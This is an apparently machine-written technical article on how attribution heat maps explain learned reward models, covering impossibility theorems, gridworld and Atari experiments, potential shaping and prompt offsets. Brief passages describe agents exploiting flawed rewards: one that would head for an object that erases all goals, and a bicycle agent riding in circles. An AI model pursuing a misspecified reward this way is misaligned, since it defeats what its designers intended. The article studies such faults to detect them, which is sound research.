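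In one test, the researchers calculated a constant to shift the input by, so that the heat map from gradient times input would resemble a drawing of a cat. They kept the constant small enough that the digit stayed visible. The cat then appeared in the heat maps from gradient times input and from integrated gradients with either baseline, as an explanation of why the network recognised a digit, even though the network's outputs had not changed. One method, PatternAttribution, was unaffected by any of the shifts because it derives its reference from how the data vary.

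A defender of integrated gradients can answer that the two heat maps use different baselines. Zero means a black pixel in the original encoding and a white one after the shift, so both heat maps may be right. Adding the same constant to the input and the baseline leaves the attributions unchanged, because the difference between the two stays the same, as do the gradients along the path. The experiment shows that it is a mistake to use zero, or the darkest value, as the baseline without asking what it stands for.

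Kindermans and colleagues remark that anyone would spot a distortion such as a cat in an image, but a similar one in a language or audio model might go unnoticed. Gradient times embedding implicitly uses the zero vector as its baseline, though training doesn't give that vector any particular meaning as an absent word. The researchers claim only that at least one harmless transformation misleads many methods. Normalising the data would have undone the shifts they used, but they warn that it might not work against other transformations.

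### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a limit on every feature attribution method that is both complete and linear, so switching from one such method to another would not avoid it. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, the family of Shapley methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced.

With a single input one can see the difficulty without the theorem. Take three reward functions that all score 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$:

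| Reward function | Attribution to $x$ | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | score rises |
| $\min(1, 2x)$ | 1 | score does not change |
| $\min(3x, 2 - x)$ | 1 | score falls |

Completeness forces an attribution of 1 in every row, since there is only one input to receive the difference. The 1 doesn't show whether the score will rise, fall or stay the same if $x$ increases a little, because the attribution depends on the scores at the two ends of the line, not on how the score changes near one end.

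Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many inputs under two assumptions. First, the question is about the model's behaviour in some neighbourhood of the input, while the baseline reaches outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough that behaviour near the input does not determine behaviour farther away, a condition neural networks easily meet. One can then keep a model the same around the input and alter it elsewhere, which changes the attribution without changing the answer to the question.

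Suppose someone guesses at random whether raising an input would raise the score. If they say "yes" 70% of the time, they will be right in 70% of the cases where the answer is yes and in 30% of the cases where it is no. These two rates add up to 100% however often they say yes. The theorem shows that no rule for reading a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total across all models in the class.

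The theorem describes the worst case, and a particular trained reward model may behave far better. But Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained models, and found methods performing close to random guessing there too. A complete attribution still divides up the difference from the baseline, by definition. The theorem does not cover the raw gradient, which is not complete, and their paper shows that the gradient succeeds for small enough changes to the input. Sarpong and Commey take the theorem to mean that disagreement among attribution methods is mathematically unavoidable, which is broader than what it proves.

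The paper's practical advice is to state the task exactly and then evaluate the model repeatedly on it. To find out whether a reward model gives higher scores to responses with apologies, one can write twenty versions of a response with apologies and twenty without, then score all forty. This requires no theory of how to assign credit to inputs, but the result covers only the versions tried. Arora and colleagues see their own method as an instance of the same advice. It learns an ordering of a network's components by directly minimising a user-chosen loss. The theorem does not apply to it because it does not guarantee that credit adds up to a particular total.

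*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result about retraining. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on different ones. No feature ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay stable across models, and order every pair of features. Someone auditing one finished reward model can give up stability without much loss. But if a developer retrains the reward model on the same preferences, the earlier heat map may no longer apply.

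### Evidence from large language models

Most of these demonstrations use small functions, tabular data or digit images. Recent tests on language models suggest that the problem persists at larger scale, although the quality of the evidence varies.

Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 paragraphs by joining a passage from a story to a passage that answers a science question. They scored each method by the attribution it placed on the words supporting the answer, minus the attribution it placed on the story. Integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four language models, which means it placed more attribution on the irrelevant story than on the supporting words. ContextCite, which like LIME fits a linear model to the effects of many deletions, scored between −0.09 and −0.18, and HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10.

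These figures call for caution. The researchers report scaling attributions to a total of one. HETA's attributions are never negative, so its score could not exceed 1 on that scale, and the published numbers must be on a different one. The researchers also designed the benchmark on which their own method wins, and used two other language models to choose the supporting words. The comparison therefore shows whether attributions fall where a reader would expect them, which they can do without predicting how an edit changes the output. Pramanik and colleagues also describe ContextCite as sensitive to redundant passages, a weakness that is more relevant here because it is the problem of the two apologies in a longer text.

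Arora and colleagues used a benchmark that tests interventions. It ranks a network's internal components by attribution, replaces the low-ranked ones with their values from a different input, and checks whether the model still prefers its original answer. On four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, their learned ordering did significantly better than gradient times input and integrated gradients. It also did better than replacing one component at a time, which measures the exact effect of each component alone. We would expect this if many components duplicate or depend on one another, although the benchmark does not isolate that cause. Arora and colleagues also note that the benchmark's main score can favor large sets of components over small ones, and they add a second measure to correct for this.

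Neither study tested a reward model. But redundancy and flat slopes affect attributions in the same way whether a network outputs a word's probability or a score, so the same problem can occur in reward models. How often it matters there has to be measured, and Nadaf's *reward-lens* compares attributions with interventions on reward models.

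## Experiments on learned rewards in gridworlds and Atari games

Games are convenient for checking a reward model because they compute a true reward to compare it with. In the December 2020 study that raised the question, Michaud and colleagues examined learned rewards for simple grid mazes and Atari games. Their abstract reports that existing techniques "often attend to irrelevant changes in reward output". In the experiments, changing the inputs that heat maps highlighted did change the learned reward, sometimes by a lot, but policies trained on the changed rewards still learned to play.

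The researchers had two reasons for examining the reward model itself instead of watching a policy trained on it. If a policy plays badly, a developer can't tell whether the reward model was wrong or the training failed to find a good policy. They also expected goals to stay simpler than the behaviour that achieves them. In an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a visitor being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns but can predict where the car will end up.

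### How they built and examined the reward models

For each environment, the researchers recorded an expert policy's transitions and the true reward for each one. They then fitted a neural network to these rewards by regression, adjusting it until its outputs were close to the true values, and used no human judgements. This ought to give more accurate models than learning from noisy human data, so they found it striking that the models still followed surprising rules. However, expert play contains only the situations that an expert gets into, and a model can fit all of them with a rule that fails elsewhere.

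"Understanding Learned Reward Functions" makes heat maps from raw gradients for the gridworlds, where single pixels matter, and by blurring regions of the image for Atari. It also computes the reward model's scores for inputs made by hand, including some that might never occur in the game. It uses the heat maps to form hypotheses about the reward model and the handmade inputs, which take longer to prepare, to test them.

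Michaud and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, Shapley values and two methods designed for neural networks, Guided Grad-CAM and DeepLift. They report in one sentence, without figures, that all four performed poorly in their setting. They don't state a measure of performance, so "poorly" could mean that the heat maps failed to predict score changes or only that they were hard to read. The remark is therefore weak evidence about which method is more faithful.

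### A gridworld reward for having no goal in view

In the CoinFlipGoal environment, an agent moves around an 11-by-11 greyscale grid towards a goal block. The goal appears at random in the top left or the bottom right at the start of each episode. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. To compute this, the environment's code finds the goal in $s$, the state before the move, and checks whether the agent covers it in $s'$, the state after.

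The gradients were far larger for the pixels of $s'$ than for those of $s$. A model that ignores $s$ cannot follow the code's rule, because an agent standing on the goal hides it. The researchers therefore guessed that the model had instead learned to output 1 if no goal is visible in $s'$ and 0 if one is. Small gradients alone could not confirm this, so the researchers tested the guess on three hand-made transitions.

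| Hand-made transition | True reward | Score under the guessed rule | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent reaches one | 1 | 0 | close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent reaches one | 1 | 0 | large negative number |

The learned score is wrong in every row. A rule that rewards the disappearance of a goal between $s$ and $s'$ would also fit the training data, but the first row is evidence against it because the goal there is missing from the start. The score in the last row also differs from the 0 predicted by the guessed rule. All three scores fit a function that falls as the number of visible goals rises, and Michaud and colleagues likewise conclude that the model gives negative reward for goals in view.

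This happened because of the training data. CoinFlipGoal has a single goal, which goes out of view only when the agent covers it. "No goal visible" and "agent on the goal" therefore coincide in every training transition, like the citation and the reference list in the earlier example, so regression could fit the data equally well with either rule.

The researchers next used the same reward model in a new environment, TwoGoals, which has a goal in both corners. The true reward is still 1 on a goal and 0 elsewhere, but the learned score was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Policies trained on the learned scores earned almost the same return (total true reward per episode) as policies trained on the true reward, although comparing the scores directly with the true reward would make the model look broken. This is probably because reaching a goal still scored higher than not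 reaching one. The paper relates such cases to changes like rescaling and potential shaping, which alter scores without altering the best policy.

Michaud and colleagues say that learned rewards can "sometimes get lucky" in this way, and they describe an environment where this one would fail, a grid with an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. An agent maximizing the learned reward would go to this object, since an empty grid scores close to 1, and would earn a true return of 0. They did not build this environment, but they had measured the score on which the prediction rests. The gradients, followed by one edit that removed the goal, exposed this fault in the reward model. A developer who looked only at returns in TwoGoals would have missed it and approved the model.

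### The ball and the score display

In the Atari experiments, the true reward was 1 when the player scored a point and 0 otherwise. The reward model was a convolutional network, a type designed for images, and took a stack of the four latest frames as input. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the ball's position was most consistently salient, which makes sense because a point is likely only when the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the most consistently salient region was the score display at the edge of the screen.

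Seaquest and Breakout both display a score, but they update it at different times. Seaquest changes the display in the same step as the reward, so the new score is already visible in $s'$. The network can simply detect that those pixels have changed between frames, without reading the digits. Breakout updates its display one step after the reward, too late to help predict it. Michaud and colleagues conclude that anyone testing a reward-learning algorithm on Atari should remove the score display, since otherwise the model may learn nothing about the game.

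They then removed the display and ran the reward models they had trained with it. The Breakout model still gave 0 and 1 at the right times, but the Seaquest model's output became far noisier. Both results matched the heat maps, which had highlighted the display for Seaquest but not for Breakout.

Finally, they used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train policies for 10 million steps on the true reward and on the learned one. All the learned rewards were learned from observations with the display present. The returns below are calculated from the game's true reward.

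| Environment | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout with score display | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout without score display | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest with score display | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest without score display | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

The paper's argument depends on the last row. The reward model had lost the input it relied on most, but a policy trained on its noisy scores still reached a return of 540, compared with 934 for a policy trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues call this "somewhat comparable" and better than random play, though they do not give the return of a random policy.

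### What the returns can and cannot support

The Atari returns are weaker evidence than the gridworld ones. Removing the display cut the Seaquest return from 1746 to 934 even for policies trained on the true reward. That reward does not depend on the display, so something else must have caused the drop, perhaps what the policy could see or chance differences between training runs. With the learned reward, the return fell by 24% in Seaquest, where the scores had become noisy, and by 37% in Breakout, where they had not changed. If damage to the scores caused these drops, Seaquest should have had the larger one. The table gives no intervals or number of runs, so readers cannot distinguish such effects from noise.

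A policy can earn a fair return from a reward that ranks many behaviours wrongly, so the return in Seaquest does not establish that the noise in the scores was inconsequential, meaning that it left the ordering of behaviours unchanged. The near-identical returns in TwoGoals are stronger evidence of an inconsequential change, although their confidence intervals reflect only the limited number of evaluation episodes and not how the result might vary with another reward model.

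The study's finding is narrower than its abstract may suggest. It shows that a heat map can correctly identify an input that changes the score, and that the policy can still succeed when that input changes. It provides no evidence that heat maps highlight inputs that don't affect the score. In the gridworld and in Seaquest, the scores changed when the researchers changed the inputs the heat maps had highlighted.

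Michaud and colleagues call their techniques conservative, because they highlight major differences along with many that do not matter. A handful of successful checks cannot show that the techniques never miss a major difference, and Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods are not guaranteed to reveal problems and could give a false sense of security. The evidence also comes from only two simple settings, with models fitted to the true reward. Rewards learned from people could contain other faults, including some that are harder to detect because there is no true reward to compare against.

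### Testing what heat maps suggest about Atari policies

The blurring technique came from earlier work on policies, where researchers used heat maps to explain how agents play. To assess those explanations, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that relied on heat maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

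They then tested three claims of their own, based on striking or popular patterns they saw while watching agents play. They used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers set the positions of objects and other parts of the game's state. Moving an object inside the game changes one thing and still produces a proper screen, unlike blurring. For each claim, they made heat maps by computing gradients, by blurring and by masking whole objects.

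Agents playing Breakout often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball through it. One claim was that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, because the heat map was bright at the tunnel. If so, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when the wall shifts sideways. It faded when the researchers moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent may still aim at tunnels in some positions, but the heat map did not show that it aims at them wherever they are.

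Another claim concerned the score display in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the display was often as bright in the heat map as the agent's own figure. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it constant, or made it count down from 3,000. These edits reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, typically because the agent died early, while the display's brightness followed nearly the same pattern over time as before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.041 and 0.274. The heat map had correctly highlighted the display as something that affected play, but the display's brightness was almost no help in predicting how much reward a particular edit would take away.

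The last claim had weaker support. Enemies in Amidar seemed to become brighter as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to respond to nearby threats. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support this. One of the five enemies was somewhat brighter when close, and another was slightly brighter when far away. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations between distance and brightness were all between −0.063 and 0.039.

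Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are useful for exploration but cannot explain behaviour without further tests. Their evidence comes from two games and one type of agent. It concerns interpretations of what an agent has learned, not whether blurring a region changes the network's output. The effect of blurring is much easier to determine for a reward model, which returns one number per transition.

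Michaud and colleagues tested the importance of the Seaquest display by removing it. Their explanation of the Breakout model, based on a heat map, is that it responds to a ball that is near the bricks and moving towards them. This is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because they report no experiment that moves the ball.

### Other work on learned game rewards

Michaud and colleagues had at least one precedent, though they believed they were the first. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), Brown, Goo and colleagues trained reward models on ranked examples of play to assign higher total reward to better-ranked sequences. An appendix includes attention maps for their learned Atari rewards, including one for Breakout. They were mainly concerned with performance, and agents trained on these rewards often scored more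 than twice as much as the best example.

The closest work that Michaud and colleagues knew of was *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), by Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos. By Michaud and colleagues' account, the method first fits decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, to a given reward function. It then finds the features that matter across all states using Gini importance, which measures how much the questions about a feature help the tree separate the cases. It uses LIME to find the features that matter for individual states. Russell and Santos hold that if the two orderings of features agree well, people can trust them as an explanation of the reward function.

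Michaud and colleagues object that the original reward function may have faults that the simplified model does not reproduce. In CoinFlipGoal, for example, a tree that checks only whether the agent is on the goal would match the learned scores on ordinary transitions. Both measures of importance could then agree on the intended feature without revealing that the network rewards an empty grid, because nobody would have tested the network on one.

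Research in this area has grown slowly. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) cites an earlier description of it as "less developed" than other work on explaining reinforcement learning. Later work by Jenner and Gleave, *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022), simplifies a reward function before explaining it.

Another line of work addresses a limit of heat maps for single transitions by comparing whole sequences of actions. Kobialka, Pferscher and colleagues (2026) note in *Attribution-based Explanations for Markov Decision Processes* that attribution methods have mainly dealt with static inputs at one point in time, so they fail to carry over to sequential decisions. A policy maximises a sum of scores, so comparing sequences is closer to what it learns from.

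In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert explained learned rewards by showing a short stretch of an agent's behaviour beside an alternative that starts from the same state, with the average reward for each. A program searches for alternatives that are short and similar to the original but differ clearly in reward. The researchers tested the method on a gridworld in which an agent rescues people from a burning building, with a reward model learned from 1,000 expert demonstrations.

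Wehner and colleagues tested how much the explanations convey by training a second neural network on 800 of them, as a stand-in for a human reader, and using it to predict the rewards of new sequences. They measured success by correlation, which doesn't change if a constant is added to all the rewards or if they are all multiplied by a positive factor. The predictions were much better than those of a network trained on randomly generated comparisons, but their correlation with the actual rewards reached only about 0.60, which means they accounted for roughly a third of the variation. The study tested one reward model in one environment and no human readers, and Wehner and colleagues note that the reward model was noisy.

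An agent could actually carry out their alternatives, which is an advantage over many handmade inputs, but this also limits what the alternatives can reveal. In CoinFlipGoal, no sequence of actions makes the goal disappear without the agent covering it, so a search over possible behaviour would never produce the empty grid that exposed the learned rule.

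## Score changes that cannot affect what is learned

Policies trained on learned scores did well in the two-goal gridworld, even though those scores differed from the true reward almost everywhere. This is possible because several kinds of score change leave the ordering of policies unchanged. Heat maps of individual scores show these changes along with the ones that do alter the ordering.

### Potential shaping

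The best-known kind comes from attempts to speed up learning. An agent that earns a reward only at the end of a long task gets little guidance on the way, so developers add smaller rewards for progress, which can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 account by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

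Klassen reduces the problem to a task in which each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If every step to the right also earns a bonus of 3, stepping right and then left earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the agent can repeat this forever. Subtracting 3 points for each step left fixes this, because a loop then earns no net bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this remedy general. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add to each reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

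$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Their theorem states that this change, called potential shaping, never alters which policies are optimal, whatever the potentials are. The proof only requires adding up the rewards. Write $G$ for the original return of a sequence, its discounted sum of rewards, and $G'$ for the shaped one. Over the first $n$ steps the added terms are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_{n-1})\big)$$

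The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the second, and so on along the sequence, like the sections of a telescope sliding into each other. What remains is $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the task goes on forever, $\gamma^n$ shrinks to zero and takes the first term with it. If the task ends, the theorem requires the final state to have a potential of zero, and the first term vanishes again. In both cases

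$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount. This leaves the ranking of all policies, including bad ones, unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), which catalogues such results, adds that shaping also preserves each action's advantage. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

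### A chain of three states

Suppose an agent moves from A to B and then to C, where the task ends. It earns 1 for entering C and nothing for entering B, and the discount is 0.9. The potentials are 10 for A, 20 for B and 0 for C.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −19 |
| Return from A | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 8 + 0.9 × (−19) = −9.1 |

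The return falls by 10, the potential of A, but this changes no decision. If the agent can also go straight from A to another final state, D, for a reward of 0, shaping lowers that route's return from 0 to −10. Going through B is therefore better by 0.9 with or without shaping.

Suppose that a coloured tile in the image marks state B, and that erasing the tile reduces the potential of B to zero. Under the original reward, erasing it changes neither score. Under the shaped reward, erasing it from the next state of the first transition lowers the score from 8 to −10, so the tile receives an attribution of 18. Erasing it from the current state of the second transition raises the score from −19 to 1, so the tile receives an attribution of −20. The tile would be the brightest object in both heat maps, and a reader might conclude that the model rewards reaching B and penalises finishing the task.

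Each attribution correctly predicts how erasing the tile changes the score of its own transition. But the first transition must be followed by the second (or some other way of leaving B), and a heat map of one transition cannot show that the two attributions cancel over the sequence: $18 + 0.9 \times (-20) = 0$.

The condition on final states matters. If C had a potential of −5 and D kept a potential of 0, the route through B would return −13.15 and the direct route would still return −10, so the agent would learn to avoid C.

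### Rescaling and redistribution

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves the ordering of policies, because it multiplies every return by that number. Attributions from removal, gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values are all multiplied by the same number too, so a heat map scaled to its own largest value looks the same.

A change that preserves only the order of individual outcomes can still affect what is learned. For example, if three outcomes score 3, 2 and 0, a policy that always reaches the second averages 2, and one that reaches the first and third equally often averages 1.5. If the second outcome's score drops to 0.1, the outcomes keep their order, but the first policy now averages 0.1 while the other still averages 1.5, so the ranking of the policies reverses.

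Skalse and colleagues describe another harmless change, which they call redistribution over next states. Suppose an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability and earns 1 either way. Changing the rewards to 101 for red and −99 for blue keeps the average at 1. The agent can't choose the colour, so its decision stays the same. But replacing red with blue in the image now changes the score by 200 points.

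This depends on the probabilities. If a change in the environment makes the red room 60% likely, the original reward still averages 1, but the redistributed one averages 21. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for actions whose outcome probabilities differ between two environments, a redistribution that is harmless in the first can give any average reward in the second. Rewards for transitions that cannot occur are the extreme case, since they affect nothing until the environment changes to make those transitions possible. An object that removes every goal would have done this for the learned maze reward.

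Potential shaping doesn't have this weakness, because the cancellation holds whatever the transition probabilities are, as long as the policy trains with the same $\gamma$ that the shaping uses. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change except positive rescaling may produce a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment. Redistribution requires such knowledge. An auditor may therefore have to know where the policy will train before dismissing a highlighted input as inconsequential.

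A weaker requirement is that only the best policy must stay the same, which permits more changes, such as giving a bad action a much lower score. Skalse and colleagues advise caution here because reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy, so the ordering of the other policies can also matter.

### Which potentials the training data rule out

Two reward functions that rank all policies the same way are equivalent for the policy, but it may still be possible to distinguish them using the training data. Suppose people choose between clips according to the Bradley-Terry model, with each clip's return as its score. Under the original reward in the chain, people choose the clip from B to C over the clip from A to B about 73% of the time. Under the shaped reward they almost never do, because its return is −19 and the other clip's is 8. With enough such choices, training could rule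 out the shaped reward.

Comparisons of complete episodes can't distinguish the two rewards. The route through C beats the route to D by 0.9 under both, so both predict that people will choose it 71% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove the general version of each result, assuming unlimited data and people who choose exactly as the model supposes. Comparisons of fragments of any length determine the reward of every possible transition, while comparisons of complete episodes don't determine the potential, except that it must have the same value at all starting states.

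A heat map of a reward model trained on complete episodes could therefore largely reflect potentials that annotators' choices neither support nor contradict. The Atari models of Michaud and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because they were trained by regression onto known rewards, which penalises any potential that appears in the training transitions.

### The prompt offset

For a language reward model, the prompt plays the part of the starting state. People normally compare two responses to the same prompt, and never one starting state with another, so the data leave even more open. Let $c(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone, and add it to every score:

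$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

The prompt offset $c(x)$ cancels from the difference in score between any two responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the constant added to the scores can therefore differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted choice. The training loss also stays the same.

Take two responses that score 2 and 1, and a word in the prompt that adds 3 to both.

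| | First response | Second response | Difference | Probability of preferring the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the word | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Prompt with the word | 5 | 4 | 1 | 73% |
| Attribution to the word | 3 | 3 | 0 | |

A heat map of either response's score attributes 3 points to the word, which is more than either response would score without it. But the word does not affect which response the model ranks higher.

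When an attribution method deletes a word from prompt $x$, it compares the response's score under $x$ with its score under the shortened prompt $x'$. The difference between these scores includes the difference in the prompts' offsets, $c(x) - c(x')$. *Poolwise* (2026) makes this point about moving responses between prompts, and notes that pairwise training leaves the offsets' contribution undetermined. Changing the offsets can make differences between prompts account for almost none or almost all of the variation in scores, without changing the loss or any ranking within a prompt. Training by regression on numerical ratings would remove this freedom, because a prompt whose scores were all 3 points too high would add to the loss.

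Image classifiers have a more severe form of the same problem. A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax, which reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula when there are two options. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds $\nabla g(x)$ to every logit's gradient. Since $g$ can be any function of the image, a single logit's gradient can take any form without affecting the classifier's predictions.

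A classifier computes all its logits from the same image, so $g$ can depend on every pixel. But a reward model's preference compares the scores of two texts that share only the prompt, so $c$ can depend only on the prompt. Adding an offset therefore changes the attributions of prompt words but not those of response words. It can still change a response word's share of the total. For example, if a response word has the only nonzero attribution, 1 point, and an offset adds 3 points to a prompt word, the response word's share falls from 100% to 25%.

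Srinivas and Fleuret ask why heat maps of ordinary classifiers look so orderly when gradients could take any form without changing the predictions. They hypothesize that the logits also carry information about what images of each class look like. In experiments on small photographs, training that strengthened this information made the gradients more structured and more explanatory, and weakening it had the opposite effect. An orderly heat map can thus reflect regularities in the data that don't help tell the classes apart. The prompt offset of a trained reward model could likewise be orderly, for instance by tracking the prompt's topic, without affecting any preference.

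### Why the offset does not reach the policy

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write out the policy's usual objective, including the penalty for drifting from the starting model, or reference. For a single prompt, with $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, it is

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

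Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy writes response $y$, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all responses. Solving for $r$ gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

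$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The policy affects only the second term, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. An offset multiplies both $Z(x)$ and every numerator in $\pi^*$ by $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$, so this factor cancels. If the reference produces only the two responses in the example, each half of the time, and $\beta = 1$, the best policy produces the first one 73% of the time, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 5 and 4.

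This result describes where training would end if it ran perfectly, but the offset also drops out of the individual steps of some algorithms. GRPO, a common choice for language models, samples a group of responses to one prompt and trains on each score's distance from the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

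Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns scores of 2 and 1 into +1 and −1. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same result, so adding 3 to both scores changes nothing. RLOO, the method that Razin and colleagues use in most of their experiments, subtracts the average score of the other responses to the prompt, which also cancels an offset shared by all the responses. PPO subtracts an estimate that a second network learns, so an offset can add noise until that network has learned it.

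### Attributing the difference between two responses

The remedy follows from the formula. Instead of explaining $r(x,y)$, explain

$$D(x,y_1,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

which contains no prompt offset. It is also the logarithm of the odds that the model prefers $y_1$. For removal, gradients and integrated gradients, one can compute a prompt word's attribution in each score, with the same baseline, and subtract. In the table above this gives 3 − 3 = 0.

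Unlike a single score, a difference also has a natural zero, where the model has no preference between the two responses. If both responses have the same baseline text, $D$ is zero at the baseline, so the attributions from integrated gradients add up to the difference itself.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, use integrated gradients in this contrastive form, though on language models and not on reward models. They explain

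$$f(x) = \log P(y_{\text{pos}}|x) - \log P(y_{\text{neg}}|x)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the language model gives to a preferred or a dispreferred response. Their aim is to adjust the model's internal activations so that it produces fewer toxic or false responses, and the attributions tell them which input tokens to build the adjustment from.

They also checked the attributions by removing input tokens. On a test of truthfulness, with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, removing the tokens with the most negative attributions raised $f$ substantially, and removing those with the most positive attributions lowered it. This supports the signs of the attributions for groups of tokens, but not their sizes. It also doesn't show what contrasting achieves for a reward model. Probabilities must add up to 1 over all responses, so $\log P(y|x)$ has no free offset to remove. The contrast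 instead removes the effect of words that make both responses likelier at the expense of others.

Prompt words can still receive large attributions for a score difference, and they should, because a prompt word often affects which response is better. Suppose a long answer scores 3 and a short one scores 2. Adding "briefly" to the prompt raises both scores by an offset of 3 and takes 2 points off the long answer for ignoring the instruction, so the scores become 4 and 5. In separate heat maps, "briefly" receives +1 for the long answer and +3 for the short one, so the model appears simply to reward the word. For long minus short, it receives −2, which moves the difference from +1 to −1 and reverses the preference.

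The attributions depend on the other response. If both responses apologise, the two apologies may contribute equal and opposite amounts to the score difference, so the pair reveals little about how a policy could gain by apologising more. Comparing with a response that doesn't apologise would show the effect of apologising. Subtracting the average score of many responses to the same prompt also removes the offset, but the attributions then depend on which responses went into the average.

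In games, the corresponding step is to compare the returns of whole sequences from the same starting state. Comparisons of shorter stretches of play can retain part of the potential, because $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ cancels only if it has the same value at the end of both stretches. Canonical forms work on the reward function itself, replacing equivalent rewards with one standard representative.

### When these changes do matter

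Developers use shaping because it can change how long an agent takes to find the best policy without changing which policy is best. Klassen notes that if each state's potential equalled the best return obtainable from that state, the best return under the shaped reward would be zero from every state, and learning would be easy. A badly chosen potential can slow learning just as much.

If the agent in the chain can also wait at B for a reward of 0, shaping turns that reward into $0.9 \times 20 - 20 = -2$ per step. Waiting forever is then worth −20, which is still 1 point worse than leaving for −19. Suppose the agent starts with an estimate of 0 for each action and, after each try, replaces it with the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Under the original reward, the agent needs only one try at leaving to learn that it is better than waiting. Under the shaped reward,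 the estimates after one try of each are −19 for leaving and −2 for waiting. The estimate for waiting then falls slowly, to −3.8, −5.42 and so on, and takes 29 updates to drop below −19. If the agent had started with estimates of −20 at B, a single try at leaving would have been enough. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this dependence on initial estimates, showing that shifting all the potentials by a constant can make learning more efficient and deriving how large the shift should be.

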